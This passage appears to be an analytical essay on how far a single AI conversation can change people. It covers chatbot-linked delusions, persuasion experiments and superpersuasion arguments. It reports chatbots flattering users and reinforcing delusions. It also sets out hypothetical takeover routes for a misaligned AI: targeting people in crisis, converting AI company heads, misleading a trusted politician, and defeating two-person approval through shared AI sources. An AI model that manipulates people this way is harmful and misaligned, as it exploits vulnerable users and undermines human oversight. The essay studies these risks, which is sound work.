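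Vulnerability seems to matter a lot. Of the 28 patients, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" because their experiences are confusing. A chatbot offers answers at any hour and may agree with the patient's own explanation. This resembles William James's account of conversion, in which a small push has a large effect on someone already close to changing. Age could also explain the difference, since first episodes usually happen to young adults, who may use chatbots more than older patients do.

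The chatbot's design may also matter. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports on an analysis of chat logs in which chatbots often reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But chatbots were also becoming more popular, and most of the study period fell after that date.

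Hospital counts give little information about how long people had used a chatbot before they became ill. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a case with a clearer timeline. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice on self-development and deeply personal matters. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, and he had not taken drugs. Over eight weeks of intense use, he developed severe mania. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market in a way that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them.

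He was admitted to a psychiatric ward, and his delusions faded after he left. Seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job. For two months a chatbot had apparently helped sustain beliefs far stranger than anything in the persuasion experiments, but they did not last once he had been treated.

Munkholm and Østergaard think the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But the mania may have come first. Mania often begins in early adulthood, and it gives people energy and makes them sleep less, so spending more and more time with ChatGPT could have been an early symptom. It could also be that a developing illness led him to the chatbot, and the chatbot's agreement then made the illness worse.

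This case took eight weeks and many conversations, so it does not show one encounter transforming a person. It does show how someone can act on new beliefs without obviously acquiring new values. Wanting to protect Europe from economic harm is an ordinary aim, and his delusion was about what he could do to protect it.

Persuasion experiments are too small to detect reactions this rare. If 0.013% of participants became psychotic, a study of 3,160 people would average 0.4 cases, and its organisers would probably exclude anyone visibly unwell. Sheffield recommends that psychiatrists routinely ask patients how much they use AI and what for. If they also recorded when the use began and when the first symptoms appeared, researchers would have a clearer idea of how often the illness came first, and whether it ever follows a single conversation.

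## Arguments about the upper limit on one AI conversation

Superpersuasion is a hypothetical ability of an AI to persuade people far more effectively than the most persuasive humans can. AI has beaten expert debaters by a few points on a 100-point scale, but superpersuasion would require a much larger advantage. No experiment has demonstrated it, and experiments have been too small and narrow to rule it out. People therefore argue about whether it is possible largely from analogy, and they often mean different things by a limit on persuasion.

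### Four meanings of a limit

Suppose an AI talks for an hour with each of a million people and tries to make equality more important to them. Someone who thinks the AI's influence has a low limit could mean any of the following:

- The average person will change little, and most of that change will fade within months.
- Nobody will change very much, not even the person who changes most.
- Only a tiny share of people will come away with lastingly different priorities.
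- The AI will rarely get anyone to do one costly thing, such as handing over a password, even if it leaves their values alone.

Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. For example, the average change in values can be small even if a few people change a great deal, and a person can hand over a password without any change in values.

The evidence for a low limit is strongest for the average effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and canvassers, AI's effect on policy opinions was still 1.9 points after about ten months. If future models doubled the immediate effect and the same share of it lasted, 3.8 points would remain, or about 0.15 SD. Most arguments about superpersuasion concern the other three claims.

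### A scale of persuasive power

One proposed scale has five levels of persuasive power, though its author would be surprised if an AI could get beyond the first half of level 4.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Closest evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Convince people of some things, but less well than a friend or a good salesperson | AI passed this level in typed arguments |
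| 2. Ordinary human | Persuade as well as a determined friend or the best salesperson at a car dealership | AI beat debaters and canvassers in typed conversations |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen | No experiment |
| 4. Beyond any human | Do the same to huge numbers of people, approaching each one differently, or make people act out of character by means nobody understands | No experiment |
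| 5. Complete control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of | No experiment |

The scale combines several kinds of limit. Level 3 is about how deeply some people change, the first half of level 4 is about how many people change, and level 5 is about what the AI can make any one person do. An AI could be better than every human at arguing about tax policy and still be unable to inspire devotion.

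### The case for a low limit

An AI in a chat window can influence a person only through words. A chess program far stronger than any human would lose to an average player if it had to start with half its pieces, and an AI limited to a few hundred words might be handicapped as severely. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He was confident that no intelligence could write ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way".

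A conversation contains far more than ten words. In the experiments with debaters, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, and it lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed. The amount an AI can write therefore seems to limit its influence, but Caplan's example is much too short to show where the limit lies.

AI may already be close to the limit of this advantage in short conversations. Reading 1,900 words takes about eight minutes at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants also needed time to think and type. An AI couldn't give them many more facts in the same time, though a conversation of several hours would leave room for more.

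A listener can also end the conversation. This greatly limits how many people an AI can reach, as campaigns that text voters have found, but it doesn't limit the AI's effect on those who stay. Leaving may also put people at a disadvantage. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people who distrust a highly competent AI will fall behind rivals who rely on it. A politician might keep consulting an AI that is usually right even if she suspects that it sometimes misleads her.

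Humans may also have little room to improve as persuaders. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that evolution shaped human minds for persuasion much more than for mathematics, so it should be harder for machines to overtake people at persuasion than at mathematics. Listeners have had just as long to learn to resist. Persuasion might also resemble noughts and crosses, in which a genius can't beat a careful child because careful play guarantees at least a draw.

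The experiments with debaters partly support this. Persuaders within each group differed little in skill, with a typical standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual humans was 9.9 points, though the method pulls unusual results towards the group average and so may understate the best performers. But AI averaged 13.9 points in the same experiments, so the best humans were not at the limit of what is possible in a typed argument about policy.

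If debaters' skill follows a bell curve, a debater as persuasive as the AI would be eight standard deviations above the debaters' average of 8.3 points, and nobody alive would be that good. However, rare geniuses may not fit the curve, and typed arguments don't test whatever draws followers to a charismatic leader.

Sceptics think even those leaders owed much of their success to circumstances. Grigori Rasputin gained great influence over Russia's last tsar and tsarina, who believed he could heal their son's haemophilia. People who didn't share this belief resisted him, and a group of them murdered him. Such leaders also tend to rise only once, in one country, so nobody knows whether they could have succeeded elsewhere.

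*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* replies that an AI could wait for the right circumstances. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him an opportunity. An AI could also support many ambitious people at once and give more help to those who made progress. This is a reasonable answer about gaining power, but Lenin and Rasputin both needed years, so they are poor evidence about a single conversation.

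### The case for a high limit

The most persuasive person in history doesn't necessarily set the limit for AI, just as the fastest sprinter doesn't set the limit for a car. AI's lead over the debaters is a small example of a machine outperforming people at persuasion. But passing a human record doesn't show how much further a machine can go, and ten months later AI's lead over human persuaders was only 1.5 points.

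An AI could combine the methods of many persuaders. Suppose ten preachers each convert 2% of any audience. An AI that had mastered all ten styles and knew which to use on whom would convert 20% if each preacher converts different people, but only 2% if all ten convert the same people.

The available evidence is closer to the second possibility. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested eight ways of getting people to sign petitions. Letting the AI freely combine all the other methods raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for the best single method. Tailoring political arguments to individuals has also added little in other experiments. An AI that understood people better might choose among methods more successfully, so this evidence doesn't rule out larger gains.

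AI can also practise more than any human. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users could hold as many conversations in a minute as a professional canvasser holds in a career. Advertisers and political campaigns already test messages on small groups, and AI could make testing and adjusting much faster, either by talking to people itself or by coaching a human who does. Even some people who worry about such tools expect them to improve gradually while defences improve too. They worry that small gains could still help an ideology spread or make public debate worse.

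Training models on tens of thousands of conversations has brought modest gains so far, adding at most 2.3 points to their effect in the 2025 political experiments. Paul Röttger, quoted in a 2025 Bocconi University article, also found that the leading models wrote only slightly more persuasive messages than models a tenth of their size or smaller. This is probably because extra size adds little once a model can write a clear, relevant 200-word argument. Later models have done better in conversation, so progress hasn't necessarily stopped.

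What an AI learns from practice also depends on what it can measure. A chatbot can measure at once whether someone says they agree, but to learn what changes a person's values for at least three months, it would have to wait three months for each result. That allows about four rounds of trial and error a year. Each round could include millions of people, but progress would be much slower than in chess, where a program gets the result as soon as the game ends. Practising on simulated people would be faster, but only if the simulations correctly predicted how real people would change over months.

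One argument for complete control is that every action a person can take must correspond to some state of the brain, so perhaps the right words could produce that state. Scientists can trigger seizures in rats by making certain neurons sensitive to light and then shining light on them. People who know the inner workings of an artificial neural network can find harmless-looking inputs that make it behave strangely. But the rats' brains had to be exposed, and finding such inputs usually takes many attempts on the same network, while an AI can't copy a listener or reset her after a failed attempt.

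*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interests and show them honest evidence for it. A persuader who does this may not need to overcome resistance. For example, as Democratic leader in the US Senate, Lyndon Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. He arranged swaps that gave senators seats they preferred, and gained influence over them even though many disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what many people wanted could find far more such deals. Binder treats this kind of persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, because it requires no manipulation.

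Binder makes a good case that AI could become very influential. But Johnson's power came from many deals in which he could offer committee seats, votes and campaign money, while a chatbot talking to a stranger may have only information and help to offer. The senators also wanted much the same things before and after the trades. Honest deals could therefore greatly increase what an AI can get people to do without making it better at changing what they value.

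Trust earned over time might make a single conversation more powerful. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician who dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen when the AI objects. The AI's next warning might change the politician's mind in minutes, even if the same words from a stranger would not. Most experiments have tested persuasion by strangers, so they may understate what one conversation with a trusted AI can do. The earlier conversations would still be responsible for much of the change.

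According to the essay, an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, but it probably could not convince people that 1 + 1 = 3.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to be much more persuasive than the best humans, because persuasive dictators have already taken over countries. The AI could start with people who are easy to influence, including children, and leave the rest until later. If it won over the head of an AI company, it could use the company's chatbots to reach almost a billion more people. The essay also cites chatbot-linked delusions as proof that people are easy to manipulate, but these delusions don't show that a chatbot can choose what a person will believe or direct that person to a useful task.

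Commenters on the essay object that persuasion depends on more than words. One cites the cult leader Charles Manson, who controlled his followers partly through drugs and power games. Another suggests that the AI could find a charismatic human to speak for it, though it would have to persuade that person first. The essay may be right about how little skill a takeover would require, but its historical examples involve years of organising and many people, so we can learn little from them about the limit on one conversation.

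### One act without a change of values

A fraudster who poses as a bank can already persuade some people to hand over their savings in a single encounter, just by changing their belief about where the money is safe. A low limit on how far one conversation can change a person's values would not prevent an AI from doing the same.

In two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did after talking to an AI. The 14,779 participants were British adults, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes. The AI asked them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, which required entering their name and email address on a separate website. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points higher in the other. In the second experiment, average support for the petitions rose by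 only 0.15 SD.

The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. The experiments compared only 15 and 8 versions, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

Signing increased mainly among people who already supported the petition. For them, the AI seems to have turned an existing attitude into an act. For example, a woman who has wanted nuclear disarmament for years may never have signed anything because nobody asked her at a convenient moment. Encouraging people to make a specific plan raised signing by 21.2 points, compared with 16.2 for giving them information about the issue.

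Signing a petition takes little effort or sacrifice, and the participants were paid to talk. No one knows how quickly an AI's success would fall as the act required more of either, because researchers can't ethically try to persuade people to give up their savings. In a few role-played games, a person pretending to be a confined AI persuaded someone playing its guard to release it, but both knew that the outcome had no real consequences.

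Some people also count deception, bribery and blackmail as superpersuasion. These methods can get someone to act even if they dislike the persuader and disagree with everything the persuader says. Superpersuasion will seem more likely under this wider definition than if it means only the ability to win people over by talking.

Organisations can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve important decisions. If an AI has a 1% chance of persuading each of them and they decide independently, its chance of persuading both is 0.01%. But two people who rely on the same AI for information don't decide independently. The example of the politician in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* includes six sources that support the AI's false accusation, all of which got it in some way from the same AI.

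### What no transformations in 3,000 conversations would show

The most direct way to estimate how many people a conversation can transform would be to hold many conversations and count the transformations. Suppose the true rate is p, and one person's result doesn't affect another's. The chance of seeing no transformations among n people is then (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance is only 5%:

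(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If researchers followed 3,000 people after suitable conversations and found no transformations, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.1%. Among a billion users, a rate just under that limit would mean almost a million people transformed, and the study couldn't rule this out, though the true number might be zero.

| Suitable conversations without a transformation | Highest plausible rate | Equivalent among a billion users |
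|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million people |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million people |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 people |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1,000 people |

The largest political experiments, from 2025 and 2026, do not provide a much lower limit, because the researchers did not look for transformations. The experiments had almost 84,000 participants between them, and finding no transformations among that many people would have put the rate below about 0.004%. But the researchers asked about policies rather than values, and they asked most participants only on the day of the conversation. If someone had gone home and decided to devote her life to a cause, the data would show only that she had moved up the scale on one question.

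Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with almost 3,000 people after ten months, but they too asked only about the policies people had discussed with the AI. Anyone whose life changed dramatically could be among those who didn't answer. The AI was also trying to win an argument about a policy, which is a much smaller aim than changing someone's life. An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve an experiment with the larger aim.

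Even a study that asked about values could miss some transformations and count others that the AI did not cause. If it detected only half of all transformations, finding none among 3,000 people would put the upper limit at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If 0.05% of people went through a transformation in any three months anyway, a study of 3,000 people would find one or two even if the AI had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the AI had doubled this rate, researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group. The result would apply only to the AI they had tested, and a more capable one might have appeared before they finished.

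### Choosing whom to talk to

A limit based on randomly chosen people may not apply to people in a crisis, who seem more likely than others to convert suddenly. Suppose 1% of the population is in crisis. A random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them. If none of the 30 changed, the rate among people in crisis could still be as high as 9.5%, almost 100 times the limit for the whole population.

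Choosing receptive people would save an AI many conversations, though it wouldn't increase the number of people the AI could transform. Suppose one person in 100 is in crisis, and an AI could transform one in 20 of those people and nobody else. It would need 2,000 conversations per convert if it talked to people at random, but only 20 if it could tell who was in crisis. Cult recruiters benefit from similar selection when they invite people to workshops. A chatbot might identify receptive people more easily, because users tell it about their divorces, debts and illnesses.

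It helps less if the AI needs one particular person. A million converts among a billion users might not include the head of any AI company. Having several possible targets improves the odds. If an AI had a 0.1% chance of converting each of 50 suitable people, its chance of converting at least one would be about 5%:

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody raises the alarm. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports that a friend of its author doubts this, because people, unlike software, notice strange events and adapt to them. If the AI approached 50 executives one after another, anyone it failed to convert could warn the rest. The essay says the heads of AI companies are probably unusually easy targets, because they tend to believe that AI will turn out well. But they are also used to people trying to influence them, which might make them harder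 to persuade. No experiment has tested either idea.
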